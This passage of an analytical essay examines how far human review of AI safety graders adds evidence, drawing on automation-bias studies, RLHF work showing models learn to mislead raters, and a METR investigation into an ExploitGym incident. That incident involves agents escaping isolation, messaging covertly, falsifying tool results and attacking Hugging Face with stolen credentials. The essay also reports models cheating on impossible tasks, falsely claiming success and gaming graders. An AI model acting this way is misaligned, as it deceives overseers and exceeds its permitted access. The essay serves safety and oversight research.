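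The study probably overstates the gains somewhat. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The people who saw quotes in the last row also took part later than the unaided people in the row above, and some had practised in between. When both groups were compared in the later round, the figures were 90.3% for unaided people and 90.5% for those with quotes. Both are still better than the AI alone, but most of the improvement came from the people and the division of work, and hardly any from the quotes.

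The last column matters most for safety. In the most accurate arrangement, about three quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences where the AI's confidence was high, so no person checked them. Likewise, a safety team that sent reviewers only the transcripts its grader scored with low confidence would never catch a new kind of deception that the grader passed with high confidence. The method also depends on confidence scores that track accuracy. The fact-checker's scores did so fairly well, but a team would have to test whether its own grader's scores do too.

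### From fact-checkers to safety evaluators

We searched for experiments on professional AI safety evaluators and found none. Such an experiment would give evaluators a set of transcripts whose correct verdicts are known, and show an AI grader's verdicts to only some of the evaluators. An AI company may have done this without publishing it.

Researchers do publish how often automated graders agree with people. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests whether unreliable websites can mislead AI search agents. Two people labelled 200 responses, and the researchers compared their labels with the AI grader's. The two people agreed with each other on 96% of the responses. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar check on an automated system that decides whether an AI application is ready for release. Two people who couldn't see the system's verdicts judged 60 cases. They agreed with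 each other on 83% of the cases, but one agreed with the system on only 67% and the other on only 63%.

These checks help people decide whether to trust a grader, but they don't show how the same people would have judged if they had seen the verdicts first. If seeing the verdicts had raised their agreement with the release system from about 65% to, say, 90%, most of that agreement would have been worthless as a check. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether agreement would have risen.

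The studies by Recchia's and Jain's teams come closest to answering this question, but their participants were online workers and freelancers. Recchia and colleagues say the strong bias they saw may not carry over to expert judges. A safety evaluator reading a transcript usually has more of the relevant evidence than a freelancer with a question about Lojban. However, the AI's conclusions still misled Jain's workers even as they became more accurate with practice.

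Most of the sessions were also short. The main task in Recchia's first experiment took about half an hour, and Jain's workers took part for one to three hours at a time. Only the freelancers worked for weeks, at about 16 hours each if they used the full time, and the study doesn't report whether they checked less carefully towards the end. None of the participants had colleagues waiting for their approval to release a model.

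The AI models were GPT-3.5, an early GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far weaker than the models companies now use as graders. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so deferring to them causes fewer errors on average. But their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, especially if training has rewarded the models for winning people's approval. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, although those consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

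AI errors were also more common in these experiments than they are in safety review. GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the freelancers' questions, and the fact-checker was wrong on about 40% of the doubtful sentences. A grader that is wrong on 3% of transcripts could make reviewers more complacent and more subject to the prevalence effect. In this respect, the experiments may overstate how well people review safety findings.

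*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a small study from an independent lab, found that people can also misjudge an AI's claims when no AI verdict has misled them. Ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the AI had followed its instructions or only claimed to. Their agreement was barely better than chance, and the majority view was wrong on all 15 responses that had complied. The task was deliberately hard and the volunteers weren't professionals. Even so, a safety team that hid its grader's verdicts from reviewers could still get poor judgments if the reviewers had only the model's own account to go on.

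Hiding the verdict may not remove the AI's influence either. Recchia and colleagues point out that a person judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned already knows what the model will claim. That person may expect the claim to be true because the model is so capable at everything else, or because their employer would welcome that result. Similarly, a safety reviewer who knows that the grader passes 94% of transcripts can guess its verdict on the next one before opening it. A second AI system might be biased by earlier claims too, since *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence.

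## Whether errors in AI-produced safety work are harder to catch

In the fact-checking experiments, the researchers knew which answers were right, so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones. A safety team often has no answer key. For example, if an auditing agent reports that a model is honest, the team can't look up whether that is true.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align and assess the next, and people hand over more of the safety research each time. They argue that this could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal); ordinary mistakes would be enough if reviewers didn't catch them.

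Human safety research also contains mistakes, so showing that AI agents make them is not enough to support the argument. Bowkis and colleagues claim that errors in AI-produced research will be harder to find than errors in human research, and give several reasons.

### Judgments without clear criteria

The argument starts from alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically judge badly.

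They think two such tasks matter most. The first is judging how much indirect evidence, such as a model's answers on an honesty test, reveals about what a powerful model would do if it could cause serious harm. Researchers rely on such evidence because a developer can't safely put the model in that position to find out. The second is combining many such results into one conclusion, although the results may share the same flaw. Work that looks clear-cut can involve similar judgments, such as an auditing agent's choices about which behaviours to look for and what to report.

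The main evidence that experts judge such things badly is historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected their mistakes because experiments kept exposing them. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected theirs less well. Safety research is in a worse position than either field, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because an overoptimistic assessment could be exposed by the release of a dangerous model.

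History shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often safety researchers are wrong. Safety researchers also get more feedback than the argument suggests. So far, developers have mostly been able to learn from the mistakes that came to light after a release. For example, outside evaluators caught the sandbox incident that Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 had missed, and Gray Swan found its own mislabelled runs. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But they worry that the first visible failure in later models might be a catastrophe.

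Much of the review work also involves questions with fairly definite answers. For example, a reviewer can tell from the transcript whether a model read a file outside its sandbox. The premise that errors are harder to catch applies much more to claims that no single transcript can settle, such as the one in Anthropic's August risk report that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is unlikely.

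### What training for approval does to errors

AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. When raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, training rewards both. Training therefore reduces the mistakes that raters notice but leaves the ones they overlook. Reviewers who later check the model's work are likely to overlook many of the same kinds of mistakes.

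This makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it doesn't necessarily let more errors through. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 55 and miss 45. Training then removes 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 10 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only 18 of the 55, or about a third, but they miss 37 instead of 45. Reviewers would miss more errors than before only if training also produced new subtle errors or made existing ones more persuasive.

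In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on people's ratings, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming problems. The trained models sometimes invented evidence or cited only the evidence that supported their answer. On the programming problems, they made fewer of the common mistakes that people check for.

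That is direct evidence for the mechanism, but the models were small and are now old, and an expert with several hours might have caught more errors. Companies also train models on tasks that a program can check, where persuading a person does not increase the reward.

The newer evidence is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The developers could recognise a false claim of success immediately because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a reviewer who receives the same claim about an ordinary task has to check the work.

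Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a trend that seems closer to the concern about approval. During training, the model increasingly speculated in its reasoning about how a grader would assess its output. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend in the model's training, because the model may care more about appearing to succeed than succeeding.

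But the finished model was more honest about its work than earlier models. On a test of whether models misreport their own coding, its rate of dishonest reports was about a fifth of Mythos Preview's and about a seventeenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. This is a good reason to doubt that training inevitably makes errors harder to see. The test can count only the kinds of dishonesty it can detect, so some of the improvement could reflect misreporting that has become harder to detect, though I would be surprised if that explained all of it.

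### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

AI agents can also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The wording of a scenario might also reveal to a model that another AI wrote it as a test, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. A human reviewer would see nothing unusual in that wording.

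The file name is an odd example, because a reviewer who saw it would probably notice the problem at once. Strange mistakes can be easier to catch than familiar ones, and once a team has seen one, it can search for others. Strange mistakes are hard to catch mainly when they look normal in the finished work. For instance, a researcher is unlikely to make up a result by accident, but an invented number in a table looks the same as a real one.

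This premise is also in tension with the one about approval. If AI mistakes are unlike human mistakes, a human reviewer should be a good check, like the hypothetical one who caught 27 of the grader's 30 errors. But training for approval leaves the errors that people overlook, which makes human review a weaker check. Both kinds of error can occur, and a team would want to know which is more common, because more human reading would help a lot with the first kind and much less with the second.

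Bowkis and colleagues add that future agents may produce arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they depend on unfamiliar concepts. Reviewers could then neither confirm an argument nor find the mistakes in it. This is a prediction about much more capable systems, and there is little evidence on it yet.

### Shared errors and too much to read

Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each suggesting that the next model isn't scheming. Together they are strong evidence if their possible errors are unrelated, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, one flaw in that theory could undermine them all. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of how an assessment can be badly wrong even when nobody has made a mistake in any single paper.

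Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists once did about the aether, so the argument depends on AI agents having more in common than people do. This is plausible when a team uses many copies of one model, which have the same weights and training data. But Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much more often such copies make the same mistake than people do. A team could use models from several companies, though these may have learned from much of the same text.

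Shared errors can also spread through the measures researchers use. People now mostly choose what to measure, and agents try to improve the score. If an agent proposes a flawed measure and reviewers accept it, every later experiment that relies on it will have the same flaw.

The last reason is volume. More research contains more errors in total, and reviewers who have to read it quickly will miss more of them, much as software reviewers struggled with the growing number of pull requests. A team could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would leave less to read but make the team depend on the agent's choice.

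AI systems can also find problems that people would probably miss. For the review of Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. The most notable finding was an increase in speculation about graders. If such speculation occurs in 0.1% of episodes, someone who reads 300 random transcripts has about a one in four chance of seeing a case. The summaries may have left out other problems, but without them people could realistically have read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

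### Two results that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides limited evidence that AI agents do not yet produce wrong research that convinces experts. Agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors judged the two results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

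Two results can't show much about how often experts catch bad work. Experts who rejected only half of all bad results would still reject both of these a quarter of the time. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work that looks right, and the rejections also don't show that the experts could find well-hidden errors, because a result can be poor in ways that are easy to see.

The authors' prior knowledge may explain part of their success. They had already worked on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and had their own results for comparison. They could see that something was wrong with an agent's conclusion before they found the mistake behind it, which a reviewer of a new safety finding usually can't do. Prior knowledge could also have made the authors too harsh if they undervalued approaches that differed from their own.

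A better test would mix the same agent results with results from human researchers and give them all to equally qualified researchers who had never worked on the questions. If these reviewers accepted much more of the agents' bad work than the original authors did, the authors' prior knowledge would probably explain the difference. If they also accepted more bad work from agents than from people, that would be direct evidence that AI errors are harder to catch.

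The study fits the first premise in one respect. The agents could do the engineering, where success is fairly easy to check, without producing a result the authors accepted.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of them impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They looked for ways to cheat on the tasks, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The people who investigated the attack had no earlier result to compare with.

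METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long.

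The investigators couldn't read all this, so they had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Even if the investigators had divided up a thousand pages, each would have had to read more than 55 a day for six days, while also interviewing OpenAI's staff and running experiments. They read many of the messages and some parts of transcripts, mostly ones that an agent had picked out. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

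How well they could check the agents' work varied a lot from task to task:

| What the AI agents did | How people checked it | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated when each action took place | Compared estimates with about 139,000 known times, and asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions | A typical error of 12 seconds, but a few errors of up to nine hours |
| Looked for the writers of 15 messages about the attack in an early set of transcripts | OpenAI searched again in more detail | The agents had found three writers, and OpenAI found six |
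| Searched for transcripts with falsified tool results | Compared the results with other evidence of tampering | The search found 96 transcripts but missed several cases |
| Classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack | No detailed check | Unknown |

The investigators' checks were strongest on the timing of actions, where they had right answers to compare with, and weakest on motives, which are a matter of interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues would predict this pattern. The investigators also didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several searches, including one for agents that had tried to evade security checks.

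The investigators took a while to notice some errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, which the investigators learned about only on their third visit.

A more worrying error concerned an agent in the incident that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look into it, it suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is only one case, but it shows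 that a second opinion from the same model can repeat an error and even make it worse.

The investigators expect there are other errors they haven't caught. All the falsified tool results they saw were obvious small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones, or that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have.

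METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of the analysis agents' errors. This supports the view that AI-produced analysis needs closer checking than human analysis, but it is the investigators' impression, not a measurement. They also list only the errors they caught, so readers can't tell from the list what share they missed. METR considers that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Without it, people would probably have made fewer errors but covered far fewer transcripts.

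The full report describes these limits at length, but a summary can easily omit them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's summary of the report of the same title, states that agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. It doesn't mention that an AI agent had classified the motives or that the investigators hadn't checked the classifications in detail. Someone who reads only the summary has no reason to treat this finding as less certain than the others.

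### Models that help with their own assessment

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic points out that a misaligned model could use this work to influence the tests of its own capabilities.

Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is a little circular, because Anthropic may have looked for those goals partly with evaluations that the model had helped repair. Anthropic also warns that in the future, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It doesn't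 report that its staff had already done so.

This can matter even if the model isn't misaligned. In the invented batch of 1,000 transcripts, suppose 100 long runs time out and crash the scoring program, and those runs contain 20 of the 50 violations. The model fixes the crash by making the program skip any run that timed out. The program then scores every remaining transcript correctly, but the measured violation rate is 3.3% (30 of 900) instead of 5%.

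A hurried reviewer might approve this change because it is short and stops the crash. Comparing the number of runs before and after the change would reveal the problem in a minute, but as with Gray Swan's mislabelled runs, the reviewer has to know what to check.

By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic was also using a model to check the written assessment. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. Mythos Preview found no false statements and called the draft broadly accurate. Among other things, it criticised the draft for concluding that speculation about graders hadn't affected Opus 4.8's outward behaviour without clearly acknowledging that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming (behaving well in order to do well in training).

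Anthropic published the review and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. But the summary of key findings in the published card gives the conclusion without that caveat, so readers find it only if they continue to the review.

Mythos Preview's criticism of the draft report was useful, and human reviewers facing a release deadline might not have made it. But Anthropic had asked the model to compare the draft with what staff were saying to one another. This comparison can reveal a concern that staff discussed and left out of the report, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistake in the evaluations that nobody had noticed.

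Anthropic also had to instruct the model to avoid earlier reviews. Without that instruction, Claude found the review it had written for the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one. The instruction prevented this copying, but it couldn't remove any blind spots that Mythos Preview shared with the Claude model it was helping to assess.

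## How much evidence a human sign-off adds

An AI model that checks another model's assessment may have the same blind spots. A human reviewer can also miss an error for the same reason the AI made it, or because the AI's verdict misled them. A sign-off can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many of the AI's errors the reviewer misses.

### Independence as a probability

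Suppose an AI grader is wrong about 3% of transcripts, and a reviewer working alone is wrong about 10%. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that both will be wrong about only 0.3%, or 3 transcripts in 1,000. But this works only if the reviewer is no more likely to go wrong on the transcripts that the grader got wrong than on the rest. The general rule is:

P(an error survives) = P(the grader errs) × P(the reviewer misses it | the grader erred and the reviewer saw its verdict)

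The vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the reviewer's miss rate on the grader's errors, and it can be much higher than 10%. The transcripts that the grader got wrong are probably harder than average, so the reviewer might miss 30% of its errors even without seeing its verdicts. Seeing them might raise the miss rate to 70%. In this invented case, shared difficulty accounts for the rise from 10% to 30%, and automation bias for the rest. About 21 errors per 1,000 transcripts would go uncaught instead of 3, and hiding the verdicts would still leave 9.

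The same miss rate determines how much a sign-off should raise anyone's confidence in a verdict. Suppose a reviewer accepts every right verdict and 20% of wrong ones. They are five times as likely to accept a right verdict as a wrong one, so their acceptance multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by five. In the invented batch, the odds that the grader's verdict is right start at 970 to 30, or about 32 to 1, and rise to about 162 to 1 if the reviewer accepts it. If the reviewer instead accepts 70% of wrong verdicts, the odds rise only to about 46 to 1. If they accept everything, the odds stay at about 32 to 1 and the sign-off adds no evidence.

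### The batch of 1,000 after review

The grader in the invented batch made 30 errors. It flagged 20 harmless transcripts and missed 10 violations. The number left after review depends on what the reviewer reads as well as how carefully they read it:

| What the reviewer reads | Share of errors caught in what they read | False flags left | Missed violations left | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
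| All 1,000 transcripts | 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All 1,000 transcripts | 30% | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Only the 60 flagged | 80% | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Only the 60 flagged | 30% | 14 | 10 | 24 |

A careful reviewer who reads only the flagged transcripts leaves 14 errors, compared with 21 for a careless reviewer who reads everything. But the careful reviewer's 14 errors include all 10 missed violations, and the careless reviewer leaves only 7 of those. A team that worries mainly about missed violations might therefore prefer a careless reading of everything, though a careful reading of everything would be better.

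The figures for reading everything are probably optimistic. They assume the reviewer catches the same share of both kinds of error. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, and only 10 of the 940 unflagged transcripts have wrong verdicts.

The table also omits errors that reviewers introduce. If someone reads all 1,000 transcripts and wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 right verdicts, they add about 19 errors. The reviewer who catches 80% of the grader's 30 errors then leaves about 25 in total, only slightly fewer than before the review. The one who catches 30% leaves about 40, so the results would have been more accurate without review. Re-examining each disagreement before changing a verdict would prevent many of these added errors.

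### Why high agreement can mean little

People often report the share of an AI grader's verdicts that human reviewers agreed with. In the invented batch, again ignoring any errors the reviewers introduce, a reviewer who catches 80% of the grader's errors agrees with it on 97.6% of transcripts. One who catches 30% agrees on 99.1%, and one who approves everything without reading agrees on 100%. The earlier hypothetical reviewer, who worked without seeing the verdicts and found 27 of the 30 errors, agrees on only about 88%. Ranking these reviewers by agreement alone would put them in almost the reverse of the right order.

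In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much better a model looks when the people who supply the answer key have seen its suggestions. Across the experiment, 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, an open model.

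The researchers scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. On one theme, health education and support from community organisations, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole rise came from the difference in the human labels. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

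The suggestions also made people agree more with one another. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's labels, all five chose the same label as GPT-4 in 8% of cases. When the screen highlighted its labels in advance, all five did so in 38% of cases. So agreement among reviewers who have read the same verdict is much weaker evidence than it looks. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident than those who didn't, but no faster.

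The themes were open to interpretation, and even the unaided workers often disagreed, so 0.47 isn't GPT-4's true score. Some of its suggestions may have helped people apply the themes correctly, in which case part of the rise was a real improvement in the labels. Schroeder and colleagues can't separate that improvement from undue influence. Safety reviewers probably face the same problem when they judge whether a model's tone was manipulative, but to a much lesser extent when they check whether the model opened a particular file.

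AI suggestions can influence experts too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, which they were supposed to check and correct. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. These figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance but not for matches due to copying.

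GPT-4 again looked more accurate as a result. Experts working alone applied 44.0% of the labels that GPT-4 applied, while those who saw its suggestions applied 71.4%. With only four experts and four interviews, the size of the effect is uncertain, but agreement was higher for every expert and every interview when the experts saw suggestions. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, excluding one whose work was interrupted. They may have saved some of that time on entering labels and some by thinking less about each paragraph.

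The categories themselves can also influence what people notice. Earlier in the study, two experts who could see GPT-4's list of 22 topics drew up a list of 12, most of them from GPT-4. The two experts who worked without GPT-4's list came up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4's list had not covered at all, such as policing and surveillance. Reviewers who check a grader's scores on a fixed set of dimensions may likewise overlook misbehaviour outside those dimensions.

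### What "validated by humans" should specify

If a developer reports that human reviewers validated a grader's verdicts, readers need to know which transcripts the reviewers read and how many of those transcripts the grader had marked as harmless. They also need to know whether the reviewers recorded their own judgments before seeing the grader's, how often they disagreed with the grader, and how the team settled the disagreements.

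This needn't take much space. For the invented batch, the developer could write that one reviewer, without seeing any verdicts, read the 60 flagged transcripts and a random 100 of the other 940, and that the team then overturned 16 flags and one "no violation" verdict. A reader would learn that more than a quarter of the flags were wrong and that nobody had read 840 of the transcripts. They could also estimate that the grader had missed roughly ten violations, though a single case makes that estimate very uncertain.

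Even this statement leaves out the reviewer's miss rate. The reviewer overturned 16 flags, but the developer can't tell from the review that 20 should have been overturned. To estimate the miss rate, the developer would have to test the reviewer on transcripts for which it already knew the correct verdicts.

### Whether a second person helps

A team that doubts whether one reviewer is enough might add another. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work completely independently will find 91% between them. This is because the second finds 70% of the 30% that the first missed. A third would raise the total to 97.3%.

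Inspectors usually know that someone else is checking the same work. People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. It tends to be worse when a partner performs well and when nobody can tell who contributed what. Both conditions could hold when a reviewer signs off on the verdicts of a very accurate grader.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for social loafing in people who worked with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone. The others saw marks on the defects, which they believed a robot arm had made in an earlier inspection. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

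Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. They therefore missed about 15% of the defects without the robot and 34% with it. Both groups searched the same images, so the difficulty of the defects can't explain the gap.

The two groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same amount of it with the mouse. Both reported that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who inspected after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If reviewers do the same, it won't show up in a log of which transcripts they opened and for how long.

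This is one small experiment, and the difference would fall just short of statistical significance on a standard two-sided test. The experiment also can't show that loafing caused the difference. The students had seen the robot get every defect right for three quarters of the session, so they may instead have come to trust it, as people do with other reliable automation.

Experiments with pairs of people give more reason to add a second reviewer. In one of Cymek's experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. The second inspectors saw marks supposedly from a reliable colleague, who then marked none of the nine targets in the last 80 images. The second inspectors found about three of the nine, not significantly different from the number people found when working alone. Cymek then combined their results with those of people who had inspected first, and the resulting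 pairs found about six. Pairs did roughly as well in a separate experiment where the second inspectors saw no marks.

However, the colleague in this experiment stopped marking targets altogether, which may have made the second inspectors more cautious. They searched slightly more of each image at the end, and Cymek thinks this was probably because they had noticed the misses. A reviewer would get much less warning from a grader that wrongly passes about one transcript in a hundred.

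Other studies that Cymek describes found more loafing. When people had other tasks at the same time, second inspectors who could see a reliable colleague's ratings checked much less, although the pairs still found more defects than individuals did. In another study, people monitoring an automated chemical plant loafed so much that pairs together didn't check significantly more than one person alone. A second reviewer may therefore add a lot if reviewing is their only task, but very little if they are also trying to get a model released.

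### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and other examiners verified the match. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published the official inquiry as *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The FBI withdrew the identification after examining the prints of another man, Daoud. By then Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to a later report by the same office.

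According to an unsigned case study on the website Forensic Legibility, the verifiers knew that a senior colleague had already made the identification and which candidate's print to compare. The case study argues that they ended up checking whether their colleague's conclusion was reasonable instead of working out for themselves whether the prints matched. This fits the official account by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which reports that an international panel recommended introducing blind verification, in which the verifier doesn't know the earlier conclusion.

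In its inquiry, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General was also concerned about circular reasoning. An examiner who has studied a suspect's clear fingerprint may start to see its features in a blurred one from a crime scene. The office therefore recommended that examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before comparing it with any other. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read "the model tried to hide its mistake" could find concealment in a vague sentence they would otherwise have passed over.

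Even without knowing the earlier conclusion, the verifiers might have made the same mistake, because the two prints were unusually similar in some respects and the crime-scene print was of fairly low quality. The error could reflect shared difficulty, influence or both. Either way, the extra examiners' agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated judgments would have been.

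### AI models as second checkers

A team with too few people might have another AI model check the grader instead. This avoids the problem of boredom, but the model can still defer to what another system reports. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 11 model configurations that searched computer code for security flaws. The models also received notes from a code-analysis program, some of which falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present or that one was missing.

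The false assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and for two models they raised it. Models tended to look for and find a check that was described in a note as missing, but they often accepted as fact that a check was present and moved on.

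One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. But when the researchers had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could recognise most of the false assurances but usually didn't check them during the main task.

Rewording the assurances as "claims to verify" seemed to solve the problem at first, but the improvement mostly disappeared on new code. A separate verification step worked better. On code the researchers had set aside for a final test, it raised the share of flaws deepseek-chat found from 54% to 66% when the model was given false assurances. A second model improved half as much, and that gain could have been chance.

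A grader's "no violation" is also an assurance, so an AI second checker that sees it may be most likely to accept the grader's most dangerous kind of error, a missed violation. The comparison isn't exact, because a model has to establish that something is absent to refute a false assurance about code, whereas a reviewer can refute "no violation" by finding a single violation. But the transcript may be very long, and the verdict doesn't show where to look.

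In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, with AI checkers rejecting too much good work. They had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement. The researchers also varied the recommending system's account of its own work, from no account to a detailed list of steps it claimed to have verified.

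In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the checkers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however elaborate the account. But as the accounts became more elaborate, the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. These figures come from a condition in which the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described. Identifying it greatly reduced the wrong rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations when the account was more elaborate. The rejection rates of the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed.

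The two studies' results probably differ because the errors were easier to see in one than in the other. The review that exposed a bad recommendation was always on display, so the checkers didn't have to search for it. The result doesn't show that they would have caught a hidden error, and a wrong verdict on a long transcript is more likely to be hidden.

Rejecting too many verdicts is also risky, because it gives the human reviewer good reason to distrust the AI checker's objections. If the checker rejected 60% of the grader's right verdicts in the invented batch, it would send 582 of them to a person, along with at most 30 wrong ones. The person would have to read about 600 transcripts, of which at most about one in twenty would contain a real error.

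A team can't calculate the combined reliability of a grader, an AI checker and a human reviewer by multiplying their usual error rates. Suppose the grader is wrong on 3% of transcripts, the AI checker normally misses 10% of errors, and the reviewer normally misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives less than one uncaught error per 1,000 transcripts. But if the checker misses 60% of this grader's errors, and the reviewer misses 90% of those that remain, about 16 per 1,000 will go uncaught. The team would have to test each checker on transcripts that the earlier ones got wrong to find out which figure is closer.

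## Review procedures that secure a judgment before the AI's verdict is seen

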